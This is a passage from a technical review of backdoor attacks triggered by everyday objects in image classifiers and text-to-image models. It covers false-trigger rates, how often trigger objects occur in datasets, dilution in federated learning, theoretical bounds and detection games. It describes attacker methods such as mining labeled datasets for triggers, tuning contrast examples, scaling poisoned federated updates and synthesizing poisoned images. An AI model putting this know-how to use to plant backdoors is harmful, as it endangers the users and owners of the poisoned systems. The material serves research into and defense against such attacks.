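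Exclusivity is a suitable measure for a patch that always covers the same pixels. For a natural trigger, the size of a pixel change is a poor indicator of whether an object still counts as the trigger.

A red bandana and a blue one of the same shape are far apart when measured by pixel color, although a person would call both objects bandanas and a model might too. In red, green and blue values, a pure red pixel is (1, 0, 0) and a pure blue one is (0, 0, 1), so the distance between them is √2. The largest possible distance from a red pixel is √3, to (0, 1, 1), a light blue-green. The blue bandana is therefore at √2/√3, or 82%, of the maximum distance from the red one.

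A red hat that covers the same part of the forehead as a red bandana could be much closer to it in pixels than another bandana is, even though a hat is a different kind of object. Turning the head can change more pixels than swapping one accessory for another. An evaluator who searched only for pixel changes could therefore give a bandana backdoor a high score and still miss that every bandana activates it.

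### Measures based on meaning

Before it chooses an answer, a neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers called an internal representation. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses distances between these lists instead of between pixels, which gives a precise version of the map with a region on it.

Suppose that, at the center of the cloud formed by images with the trained trigger, the target class leads the next class by a score of γ. Suppose also that no score can change by more than L for each unit of distance. As one moves away from the center, the target's score can fall by at most L per unit and a rival's can rise by at most L, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L per unit. The backdoor is therefore certain to fire within a distance of

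γ / (2L)

A lead of 6 and a maximum change of 1 per unit would guarantee activation up to a distance of 3. An image farther away may or may not activate the backdoor, so the guarantee can identify some lookalikes that will cause accidental activation but can't rule it out for the others.

Feng and colleagues also measure a generalization gap, which is attack success with the trained trigger minus average success with variants not used in training. For one backdoor, the trained trigger worked 99.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for random variants from a limited family around it and 93.5% for variants chosen for having similar internal representations. Variants from outside the family worked about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes.

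They conclude that similarity in pixels is "neither required nor sufficient" for activation. The comparison supports the importance of internal similarity, but it does not directly test the claim about pixels because it gives no pixel distances for the groups. The triggers were also faint digital patterns rather than everyday objects. For an everyday object, a small gap would also be bad for specificity, because other people would own some of the unseen variants.

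Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared false triggers with a score for similarity in meaning. Their models generate images from text, so the triggers are text, but the question of how far a trigger can vary is the same. The trigger was a complete scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, described in any wording. The researchers tested descriptions with parts missing and used CLIP, a model trained to match text with images, to score each kind's similarity to the full trigger, where 1 means identical.

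| Description | Stable Diffusion 1.5: similarity | False-trigger rate | Stable Diffusion XL: similarity | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | 0.66 | 7.0% | 0.91 | 37.8% |
| No action | 0.76 | 14.5% | 0.93 | 13.4% |
| No object | 0.72 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 0.0% |
| No scene | 0.73 | 17.8% | 0.92 | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | 0.72 | 0.0% | 0.89 | 2.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.19 | 0.0% | 0.78 | 0.0% |

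Similarity separates unrelated descriptions from near misses, but among near misses it predicts little about whether the backdoor activates. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, descriptions without the object and descriptions without the scene have almost the same similarity, yet those without the scene activate the backdoor about six times as often. The scores also aren't comparable between models, since an unrelated description gets 0.19 on one and 0.78 on the other.

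A general similarity score reflects how a typical model organizes meaning, but the backdoor depends on which details the backdoored model learned to use. Estimating accidental activations on photos therefore still requires running that model on them. The score could help choose which photos to try first, but nobody appears to have tested how well it predicts accidental activation by real objects such as bandanas or mugs.

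### When specificity costs reliability

Chen and colleagues also varied how heavily training weighted contrast examples, which here were fragments of the trigger description paired with normal behavior.

| Weight on contrast examples | Stable Diffusion 1.5: attack success | False-trigger rate | Stable Diffusion XL: attack success | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77.8% | 100% | 80.9% |
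| 0.1 | 100% | 27.9% | 100% | 29.8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 5.7% |
| 0.9 | 98.0% | 1.2% | 72.6% | 10.3% |

Raising the weight to as much as 0.5 made the trigger more specific without reducing attack success. Above 0.5, attack success began to fall, and on the larger model the false-trigger rate also rose. These rates come from fragments like those used in training. The rates of up to 37.8% in the earlier table come from newly written descriptions, so the contrast examples probably worked less well on near misses the model had not seen.

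The gains at low weights, which had no downside, match the results with images. Photos of other bandanas made the bandana backdoor more specific, and a penalty for firing on colleagues only slightly reduced Bob's attack success. In the household robots, training on paired scenes improved both specificity and attack success. In each case the model could distinguish the trigger from the innocent input, but its earlier training had not required it to.

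An unavoidable trade-off between attack success and false triggers begins where the attacker's photos and the lookalike photos overlap. A red mug in yellowish light and an orange mug in reddish light can produce the same pixels, and a distant knife or ruler may be only a few pixels long. Suppose that 20% of the attacker's photos are indistinguishable from 20% of the lookalike photos, and that the model separates all the others perfectly. If the backdoor activates on the ambiguous photos, attack success is 100% and the false-trigger rate is 20%. If it doesn't, attack success is 80% and the false-trigger rate is 0%. More contrast examples can move the model between these two results but can't produce 100% attack success with no false triggers.

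The overlap is nearly complete for innocent people who wear the real trigger, unless the backdoor also depends on something else in the picture, such as Bob's face. For lookalikes, the overlap depends on the conditions in which the attacker needs the trigger to work. If the attacker can stand close to a well-lit door camera, the model has to accept only clear views of the bandana, which are easy to tell from a headscarf. If the backdoor also has to work from across a parking lot at dusk, the model must accept a small dark blur on a face, which many other things resemble.

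## Counts of trigger objects in ordinary image collections

To predict how many accidental activations a backdoor will cause, the model's owner needs to know the backdoor's false-trigger rates and how many incoming images contain the trigger or something like it. Large public image collections give a rough idea of how common such images are, because people or software have listed the objects in each picture. An attacker can use the same lists to choose a trigger.

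### Searching labeled photos for a trigger

To use a real object as a trigger, an attacker needs pictures of it next to the things the model should misclassify, and taking such pictures is slow. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, instead searched for them in two existing collections, ImageNet (about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes) and Open Images (about 1.7 million images with labels for 483 kinds of object).

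The researchers drew a network in which each point was a kind of object, and connected two points if at least 15 pictures showed both objects. They then used four standard measures to look for the most central points. The simplest counts how many other points a point is connected to.

For each candidate trigger, they selected classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with each other, because if many of the poisoned guitar pictures also showed a chair, the model might learn the chair as a trigger. When they skipped this step, accuracy on trigger-free Open Images photos was 58% instead of 72%.

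The researchers called a trigger usable if it could poison at least five classes, each with at least 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it. Their ImageNet lists contain 25 different objects, including blue jeans, plastic bags, doormats and wigs. Their Open Images lists contain nine: wheels, tires, chairs, houseplants, jeans, dresses, suits, glasses and sunglasses. The lists are probably incomplete, since they omit chain-link fences, which the researchers also used as a trigger.

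Human-related triggers such as hands and eyes were rejected because people often appear in pictures by accident and would activate the backdoor. Jeans and glasses stayed on the lists, although the same objection applies to them because people wear them.

### Results on photos that nobody staged

The researchers trained models on about ten classes at a time, with poisoned pictures making up 20% of the training data. The table shows averages over three triggers per collection: wheels, jeans and chairs for Open Images, and jeans, chain-link fences and doormats for ImageNet.

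| Measurement | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model: accuracy on trigger-free photos | 79% | 81% |
| Backdoored model: accuracy on trigger-free photos | 72% | 70% |
| Clean model: attacker's answer on trigger photos | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoored model: attacker's answer on trigger photos | 68% | 58% |

The last row is also a false-trigger rate on benign images that contain a trigger, because no attacker arranged these photos of scenes such as a beagle on a doormat or a tiger behind a fence. The clean model's rate is 0%, so the backdoor causes essentially all of these false triggers.

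The backdoored models also lost 7 and 11 percentage points of accuracy on trigger-free photos. Wenger and colleagues do not report in how many of the additional errors the model gave the attacker's answer. If it did so in all of them, the backdoors would fire on roughly 7% to 11% of trigger-free photos, well above the rates for most of the driving models. The researchers did not separately test lookalikes such as denim jackets.

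### Correctly labeled photos of the trigger

For the poisoned classes, the researchers kept pictures without the trigger as clean examples and gave the attacker's label to every picture they used that contained it. The training set therefore had no correctly labeled picture of a guitar next to a pair of jeans. An attacker who controls only part of a training set can't arrange this, because other people's correctly labeled pictures will include the trigger too.

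A few such pictures may have remained in the ImageNet data, where software produced the object lists. In a check of 20 images, the software listed 14 objects that were not there and missed 16 that were. If those images had the collection's average of 2.9 listed objects each, the software correctly listed 44 objects and missed about 27% of those present. A picture of a dog on a doormat could then have been used as a clean example if the software missed the doormat.

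In another experiment, the researchers added unpoisoned classes. They removed pictures that also showed an object from the poisoned classes, but they do not mention removing pictures with jeans, the trigger. With five added classes, the attack success rate was 68% on Open Images and 64% on ImageNet. With ten, the rates were 63% and 58%. Jeans in the added pictures, which were correctly labeled, could have caused this decline, but so could the larger number of classes, since they did not adjust the training settings.

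### Why an available trigger is also a common one

An attacker who collects trigger pictures from ordinary photos is also measuring how often the trigger occurs. If *k* of *N* collected images contain the trigger, and the deployed model receives similar images, then among *M* new images one should expect about

*k* × *M* / *N*

with the trigger. The more easily the attacker finds poisoning material, the more benign trigger images the model will receive.

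Wenger and colleagues report how often jeans appear in Open Images with each of five classes, such as guitars and motorcycles, with counts that range from 81 to 268 and total 709. A service that receives 100,000 similar photos a day would get about 42 photos with these combinations. The jeans backdoor for Open Images fired on 75% of trigger photos, so it would fire by accident about 31 times a day on these combinations alone.

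An attacker can avoid this problem by editing or generating the poisoned pictures, and can then choose a trigger object that rarely appears in the original collection. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes using an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in existing photos. *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* (Yang, La and colleagues, 2023) notes that poisoning 5% of ImageNet would take about 65,000 pictures with the trigger, and proposes generating them.

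Yang and colleagues nevertheless recommend a fairly common trigger, so that it looks natural in the data. They prefer objects with a compatibility between 10% and 50%. Objects above 50% might activate the backdoor too often, and those below 10% rarely appear with the subject. However, they estimate compatibility by prompting a vision-language model to name five objects that would be suitable to add to each image. The percentages therefore measure how often the model names an object, which may be very different from how often the object appears in the images.

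A trigger that appeared in 10% of ordinary images and activated the backdoor in 68% of those would lower the model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, which the owner would probably notice.

### How honest images weaken a backdoor

A common trigger has another disadvantage for the attacker, because correctly labeled training images from honest people will also contain it. These images are unplanned contrast examples, like the images of eyeglass wearers in the face-recognition data of Wenger and colleagues.

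A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that an attacker wants green cars to be classified as birds and adds *m* green cars labeled "bird" to a training set of *n* honest images. A share *q* of the honest images are green cars labeled "car". If the model can't distinguish the two groups and gives "bird" a probability *p* on any green car, its loss on these images is

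−*m* log *p* − *qn* log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when

*p* = *m* / (*m* + *qn*)

The model answers "bird" only if *p* is above one half, so the backdoor works only if

*q* < *m* / *n*

For the backdoor to work, the trigger has to appear in fewer honest images than there are poisoned images. An attacker who adds 50 poisoned images to 50,000 honest ones could use only features that occur in fewer than 0.1% of the honest images. If the trigger is equally rare among the images given to the deployed model, fewer than 100 in every 100,000 would be benign images that contain it.

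This limit is approximate because a large network can memorize individual images, and poisoned photos may share a feature that clean ones lack. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who can relabel or remove the clean images that contain the trigger, as the researchers did with ImageNet and Open Images.

### Green cars, racing stripes and striped walls

Researchers have seen data from honest participants weaken backdoors in federated learning, which trains one model on many people's data without collecting it in one place. In each round, some participants train the current model on their own images and send the changes to a central server, which averages them. An attacker who participates can send changes that contain a backdoor, but later rounds of honest training may erase it.

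In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) searched CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photos in ten classes, for unusual cars. They found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls. The training set has 50,000 images, so these counts equal 0.06%, 0.04% and 0.02% of its size. The attacker's goal was to have such cars classified as birds.

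The researchers gave all the training images with these features to the attacker and none to the honest participants. The attacker took part in a single round and multiplied its changes by 100 so that they would survive averaging. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100%, then gradually declined as honest training continued.

The green-car backdoor did worse than the striped-wall one, even though the attacker had 27 green cars to train on and only nine striped walls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to the honest participants' images, so those participants' updates are more likely to overwrite the backdoor. They also state that if honest participants have images with similar features, the attack still succeeds but the backdoor disappears from the model faster.

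The evidence for each trigger comes from three held-out photos, which the researchers rotated and cropped to make 1,000 test images. Even if a backdoor works on all three photos, its true success rate could be as low as 37%, because a backdoor with that rate would still work on three independent photos about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) tested which of the honest participants' images erase the striped-wall backdoor. After planting it, they removed different classes from the data these participants trained on next. The backdoor lasted much longer when the data had no ordinary cars and disappeared sooner when it had no birds, the target class. Removing other classes made little difference.

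Training on benign images can erase a backdoor even if none of them contain its trigger. Dai and Li explain that the model represents a car in front of a striped wall much like any other car, so when honest participants train it to label ordinary cars "car", it also becomes more likely to label the poisoned ones "car". An attacker can reduce this effect by training the model to separate the two kinds of image more clearly. In their tests, an attack that did this made backdoors last 1.2 to 4 times as long as earlier attacks did. Their measurements don't show whether the clearer separation also made the backdoor fire less often on ordinary cars, though one would expect it to.

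*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, calls dilution by honest updates the biggest limitation of backdoors that rely on natural features. Some researchers remove this limitation from their experiments. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) describes excluding striped-wall images from both the honest training data and the test set to make the trigger unique. Its ordinary test accuracy therefore can't reflect accidental activations on real striped walls.

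### Southwest Airlines planes

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) directly varied the number of correctly labeled trigger images. They downloaded 245 photos of Southwest Airlines planes and shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images. They set some aside for testing and rotated the remaining 196 to make 784 training images, which the attacker labeled "truck". CIFAR-10 contained no Southwest planes, so the honest participants had none unless the researchers added some.

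The researchers then gave honest participants 50% or 90% of these images, labeled "airplane". The attack weakened as the honest share grew, both here and in their four other tasks, which involved handwritten digits, photos of people and two kinds of text. The researchers describe the attack as still relatively strong when honest participants had half of the images.

In the simplified calculation, the backdoor should stop working at exactly an equal split. But federated learning does not weight every image equally. In several other experiments from the same work, the attacker took part in every tenth round, while an honest participant, one of 200 with ten chosen per round, would take part in one round in twenty on average. Such an attacker's images would have about twice as many chances to influence the model.

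A defense can also reject updates from honest participants whose images would weaken the backdoor. The researchers tested Krum, which accepts only the update most similar to the others, after giving Southwest photos to the attacker and ten honest participants. Krum never chose an update from any of those ten.

Wang and colleagues do not expect backdoors with such rare triggers to fire often, but they warn that the errors would fall disproportionately on small groups. One of their triggers was traditional Cretan dress, for which they collected 167 photos. A backdoor with such a trigger could have a false-trigger rate near zero on a large random set of photos and still fire on most pictures of the people who wear such clothes.

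### Colors and textures

None of these studies measured how often a backdoor triggered by a color or texture fires on benign images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call false positives "not well-defined" for their backdoors, because the model also answers "bird" for many real birds. Counting "bird" answers only on cars of other colors, and subtracting a clean model's rate, would avoid that problem. The closest measurements are for yellow delivery riders and red mugs, where color was only part of the trigger.

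A color is harder to count than an object because it has no clear boundary and changes with the light. The 30 green cars come from one small collection, so they are not evidence of how common green cars are on a particular street.

The ImageNet study offers some indirect evidence about textures. Its usable triggers included velvet and hay, and it tested chain-link fences, which appear in front of tigers, wallabies and other animals. The three ImageNet triggers (jeans, chain-link fences and doormats) averaged 58%, and a separate table gives 71% for jeans. If the settings were the same, fences and doormats together averaged about 51%. A fence backdoor might therefore fire on around half of the visitors' photos that show these animals behind a fence, although the rate for fences alone could be higher or lower than that average.

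Attackers may also want a color to activate the backdoor without any action on their part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign wherever it appears. For that attacker, a common trigger does more damage, and the activations are accidental only in that nobody arranged the individual images.

### Adding up a day's activations

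The following example uses invented numbers to show how prevalence and false-trigger rates combine. A service receives 100,000 benign images a day, and its model has a backdoor with a fairly rare trigger.

| Kind of image | Share of images | Images per day | False-trigger rate | Activations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 0.1% | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Lookalike | 2% | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
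| Trigger-free | 97.9% | 97,900 | 0.1% | about 98 |
| Total | 100% | 100,000 | – | about 593 |

Lookalikes cause about two thirds of the activations, although the backdoor is almost five times as likely to fire on an image with the real trigger as on one with a lookalike. Images with neither cause slightly more activations than images with the real trigger, but so rarely that testing 1,000 of them would produce only one activation on average.

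The total depends most on how often lookalikes activate the backdoor. If the attacker used contrast examples to lower that rate from 20% to 2%, lookalikes would cause 40 activations and the total would fall to about 233. Making the trigger ten times rarer would prevent only about 86 activations, unless its lookalikes became rarer too. The real trigger would cause more activations than the lookalikes only if it appeared in more than about 0.42% of images.

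None of the studies above measured all five numbers this calculation needs (the two shares and the three rates) for a single backdoor. The ImageNet and Open Images study came closest for benign trigger images, because it counted them and tested the model on them. Counting lookalikes, which dominate the example, would require first deciding which objects resemble the trigger, and object lists made for other purposes may not include those objects.

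## Mathematical results on rare triggers

How often a trigger appears in ordinary images also limits how much accuracy a backdoor costs the model. If the backdoor changes a clean model's answers only when the trigger is in view, then on ordinary images

error of the backdoored model ≤ error of the clean model + P(trigger in view, not the target class)

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves this for molecule classifiers, but the argument applies to any kind of input. If lookalikes also activate the backdoor, the last term has to include them.

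Requiring several conditions at once makes a trigger rarer, but by less if the conditions tend to occur together. *SkillCODER* (2026), which is about detecting copied instructions for AI agents, gives an upper bound on the probability of such a trigger as a product of conditional probabilities. For a hat and a bow tie, the product is P(hat) × P(bow tie | hat). If 10% of people wear hats, 1% wear bow ties, and the two are independent, 0.1% of people wear both. But if 5% of hat wearers also wear bow ties, 0.5% of people wear both.

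### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when an attacker can plant a backdoor without adding errors on clean data. They assume two classes, neither very rare, and a correct classification rule that the model can learn. Training picks a rule with the fewest errors on the training data. The attacker poisons random examples from the non-target class with a trigger that doesn't change their correct label.

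The main quantity in this analysis is memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the model could assign any combination of labels while agreeing with the correct rule on ordinary data with probability 1. Ordinary data must therefore have zero probability of falling in these sets.

An attack provably exists if the capacity is at least 1 for the sets of images that the attacker's triggers can produce. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the proof's definition of success. When an attack does exist, the number of poisoned examples it needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the training data.

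A linear model in the plane shows how this works. Suppose each input is a point (*x*, *y*) and all ordinary data lie on the horizontal line *y* = 0. Points with *x* between −5 and −1 belong to the negative class, and points with *x* between 1 and 5 to the positive class. A clean model can use *x* as its score and answer with the sign. The attacker's trigger raises *y* from 0 to 1, and the target class is positive. Manoj and Blum's construction gives *y* a weight of twice the largest clean score, divided by the size of the trigger:

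backdoored score = *x* + 10*y*

The ordinary point (−3, 0) still scores −3. With the trigger it becomes (−3, 1) and scores 7, and even (−5, 1) scores 5. The attack always works, and the clean error doesn't change, because the new weight has no effect when *y* is 0.

The corner pixel that was dark in all of Gu and colleagues' handwritten digits is an unused direction of this kind. An attacker may not need to search for one, because Manoj and Blum proved that if the data occupy few enough of the available dimensions, a random direction will probably work.

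### When ordinary data use the trigger direction

Suppose that 2% of ordinary points have *y* = 1, regardless of their class, just as 2% of people might wear the bandana. The backdoored model classifies all these points as positive. If the classes are equally common, it gets half of them wrong, and the clean error rises by 1 percentage point.

During training, correctly labeled points such as (−3, 1) would also work against the attacker's mislabeled ones, just as correctly labeled photos of green cars would.

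Manoj and Blum's proof contains a general version of this cost. Let *q* be the probability that an ordinary image contains the trigger and belongs to the non-target class, and let *a* be the attack success rate. Every activation on such an image is an error, so

clean error ≥ *a* × *q*

This step assumes that ordinary trigger images set off the backdoor as often as the attacker's images do. Together with the upper limit for molecules, it narrows the added error to a small range. If *a* is 95% and *q* is 0.1%, a backdoor that fires only on its trigger adds between 0.095 and 0.1 percentage points of error to an otherwise perfect model.

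A bandana satisfies one of the theorem's conditions, since wearing it doesn't change who the person is. It fails the condition of zero probability, because innocent people wear bandanas too. This failure does little to protect the model's owner, because Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if the attacker can make both the clean error and the attack's failure rate as small as desired. With *q* at 0.1%, their proof shows only that the two can't both be below about 0.1%. It doesn't rule out an attack with a 5% failure rate and a loss of accuracy that nobody notices, which a real attacker would accept.

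Very flexible models can have spare capacity even when ordinary data reach every part of the input space. Manoj and Blum give the example of a rule on the interval from 0 to 1 that may switch between classes more often than the correct rule does. It can use the extra switches to mislabel single points, which have zero probability. An attacker could exploit this with one exact image, but a bandana backdoor has to work on many different photos, which together have a positive probability.

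### Density along the trigger direction

Many features vary by degree instead of being present or absent. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyzed this case for two classes. In their setup, an attacker adds the same trigger vector to a share *ρ* of the training inputs and gives them the target label. They assume that the density of ordinary data in each class falls with distance from the class average in every direction. They also assume that the loss changes smoothly with the prediction and that the trigger vector is long enough compared with the distance between the class averages. The last condition always holds if the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the averages.

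Let *h* be the probability that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger direction. If the two classes differ, *h* is the larger value. When the loss is the absolute error in the predicted probability, their theorem becomes

average loss on clean data ≤ (*r* + *h*) / (1 − *ρ*)

average loss on trigger data ≤ (*r* + *h*) / *ρ*

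Here *r* is the model's average loss on the poisoned data mixture. More training data usually makes *r* smaller, but *h* stays the same because it depends only on the trigger and the ordinary data.

The table shows the contribution of *h* when 5% of the training data are poisoned and ordinary data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* along the trigger direction.

| Trigger length | *h* | Added to the limit on clean data | Added to the limit on trigger data |
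|---|---|---|---|
| 8*σ* | 4.6% | 4.8% | 91% |
| 12*σ* | 0.27% | 0.28% | 5.4% |
| 16*σ* | 0.006% | 0.007% | 0.13% |

These are upper limits, so the actual losses may be much smaller. Wang and colleagues also proved a lower limit, which depends on the density of ordinary data around the point found by adding the trigger's shift to the class average. If this density is above zero, some loss on clean data remains however many training examples the model gets.

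For normally distributed data, the best trigger direction is the one in which ordinary data vary least. The trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to ln *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, because a clean model improves with more data and the backdoored model must match that improvement. Going from 1,000 examples to a million doubles ln *n*, so the trigger has to be about 41% longer. If ordinary data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works.

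The researchers tested the effect of trigger size by brightening a square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. When they raised its pixel value from 15 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, attack success rose from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%.

Everyday objects fit these assumptions poorly. A bandana does not add the same vector to every photo, because its effect on the pixels depends on the pose, the light and the background. The theory can also be applied to a network's internal features, which a bandana may shift more consistently.

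The density assumption is a bigger problem, because people either wear a bandana or they don't. In the plane example, 98% of points have *y* = 0 and 2% have *y* = 1. The average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so the bandana wearers are 7 standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution would put roughly one point in a trillion that far out, but the true share is one in 50. An attacker who relied on the normal distribution would expect almost no accidental activations and get many. The advice to choose a direction with little variation still makes sense, because the variance of a yes-or-no feature, *q*(1 − *q*), is small when the feature is rare.

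### Exaggerated triggers and single poisoned examples

In that analysis the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the trigger used in the attack fixed and varied its strength *α* in training. They studied linear models with about as many dimensions as training examples. For a squared loss, the weight that the model gives to the trigger direction is approximately

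weight = *Aα* / (*B* + *Cα*²)

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive numbers that don't depend on *α*. The weight peaks at *α* = √(*B*/*C*) and then falls. With a very strong training trigger, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, but it may be too small for the weaker trigger used in the attack. Clean accuracy keeps rising with *α*. Flynn and colleagues saw both effects in a deep network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They also confirmed that the direction with the least variation makes the most effective trigger.

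The proofs assume that the trigger direction is essentially unrelated to the features that separate the classes. A sunglasses trigger violates this assumption if the target normally wears dark eyeglasses, as one person did in Dao and colleagues' experiments.

Wang and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can succeed when the poisoned share shrinks toward zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. If ordinary data have zero mean and no variation along the poison's direction, the poisoned linear model makes the same predictions on them as a clean one. For other data, the difference in average loss between the best possible clean and poisoned predictors shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

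For a linear classifier with a large training set, the guarantee requires the single poisoned example to be roughly *nτ* times as long as the longest ordinary input, where *n* is the number of training examples and *τ* limits how closely any ordinary input aligns with the poison's direction. With 10,000 examples and *τ* = 0.1, that is 1,000 times as long. Pixel values have a maximum, so no photo of a bandana could meet this condition. Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter poisons worked on real datasets, but those poisons were artificial vectors, not photographed objects.

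### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function *f* that gives each input one of two answers.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a single input *x*\*, from that distribution.
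3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f*\* from the same class of functions. It must give a different answer on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The share *ε* is an upper limit on all accidental activations combined, whether the real trigger, a lookalike or something else causes them. In the invented example with 593 activations among 100,000 images, *ε* would have to be at least about 0.6%.

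The result also depends on the complexity of the class of functions, measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Linear classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. Christiano and colleagues proved that for complex classes, the best winning probability a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − constant × VC dimension × *ε*)

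where the constant stays within fixed limits. The defender can approach certainty only if *ε* is much smaller than 1 / VC dimension.

The defender relearns the function from a small sample of ordinary inputs, labeled by the suspect function, and predicts the answer on the input being tested. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. If *ε* is 0.1%, each sample can contain 200 inputs, and the chance that a sample contains none of the altered answers is at least 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. For linear classifiers in the plane, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 95% of the time. At *ε* = 0.6%, the samples have to be much smaller, and the guarantee drops to about 73%.

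A rare trigger helps this defender because accidental activations contaminate fewer of the samples from which the defender relearns the original function. However, a rare trigger also makes the backdoor harder to find with an ordinary accuracy test.

The guarantee requires a trigger that can occur in ordinary data and is chosen at random. An everyday object such as a bandana meets the first requirement, unlike a strange pixel pattern, but an attacker who deliberately picks a bandana violates the second. Without the randomness requirement, an attacker could make the original and altered functions so symmetrical that the defender could only guess between them.

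The complexity of image classifiers is another obstacle. A deep network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions, so *ε* would have to be far below one in a million for the theorem to guarantee anything better than guessing. A bandana worn by one person in 1,000 is much too common to meet that condition.

### Defenders with limited computing time

The general strategy can also take exponentially long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defense exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. They also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defense exists for general circuits of reasonable size, even when the two functions differ on only one input. The attacker can scramble such a circuit to hide the altered answer from any fast defense.

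In decision trees, a trigger's rarity makes it detectable. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and a uniformly random input follows a particular path of 20 tests only about once in a million times. If the altered function differs from the original on very few inputs, the trigger must follow a very long path in at least one of the two trees. The defender can therefore reject inputs that take unusually long paths. The proof requires every combination of input bits to be equally likely, which is far from true of photographs.

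The scrambled circuits may have little relevance to a bandana backdoor, which a model learns from labeled photos. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack cryptographic protection. If the attacker's network could learn to recognize the trigger from examples, a defender with suitable examples could use the same procedure to train a network that recognizes it.

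## Evidence on whether accidental activations reveal a backdoor

To train a network to recognize a trigger, a defender needs pictures of it. Accidental activations supply them, but only if somebody notices the wrong answers and suspects an attack. Some researchers expect people to notice, but nobody appears to have tested this, and clean models make many mistakes that look similar.

### Predictions that someone will notice

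Wenger and colleagues expect accidental activations to make the model's owner suspicious, perhaps as early as training or validation. The owner might then look for the backdoor and remove it. Dao and colleagues expect innocent people who wear the trigger to alert the owner by reporting the error.

Both are arguments rather than observations, since neither group describes a deployed system in which accidental activations exposed a planted backdoor. The measured false-trigger rates don't provide such a case either, because researchers planted those backdoors themselves. A company that discovered a backdoor this way might not disclose it, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it never happens.

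Other descriptions of the threat suggest that accidental discovery is unlikely. Mazeika (2023), reporting on a competition to detect hidden behavior in models, warns that an attack may go unnoticed until after the damage is done. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes natural triggers as objects that are present only when the attacker wants them to be. Its example is a classifier that labels anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. But soldiers wear patches every day, so unless the attacker chose a rare one, the classifier would make many mistakes before any attack.

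The closest thing to evidence from the validation stage comes from the earring backdoor. When models with this backdoor misclassified ordinary photos, they often labeled them as the target. Wenger and colleagues charted these errors for five targets, and a model owner who made the same chart would have a good clue that there was a backdoor. But earrings were a poor trigger, so an attacker would probably discard them. Two networks with bandana or sunglasses backdoors classified 94% to 100% of clean photos correctly, leaving few errors to chart.

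### What the affected person sees

Dao and colleagues' argument depends on the innocent wearer noticing the error. If a visitor wears the trigger bandana at the company's door, the system identifies the visitor as Alice and opens the door. Unless a screen shows the name, the visitor has no reason to think that anything went wrong. An employee who already has access sees no difference.

Attackers usually want to impersonate someone with more access than they have, so an accidental activation will often give an innocent person wearing the trigger more access too. People are less likely to report this than an error that harms them, such as a refused payment or a shift missing from their attendance record. At a door, discovery may be more likely later, when someone notices that an employee was recorded entering the building during her vacation.

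### Clean models that rely on bird feeders

An owner who sees the errors may still blame an ordinary weakness in the model. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for such weaknesses in classifiers trained on ImageNet, specifically cases in which an incidental object alone makes the classifier predict a class that is absent from the image.

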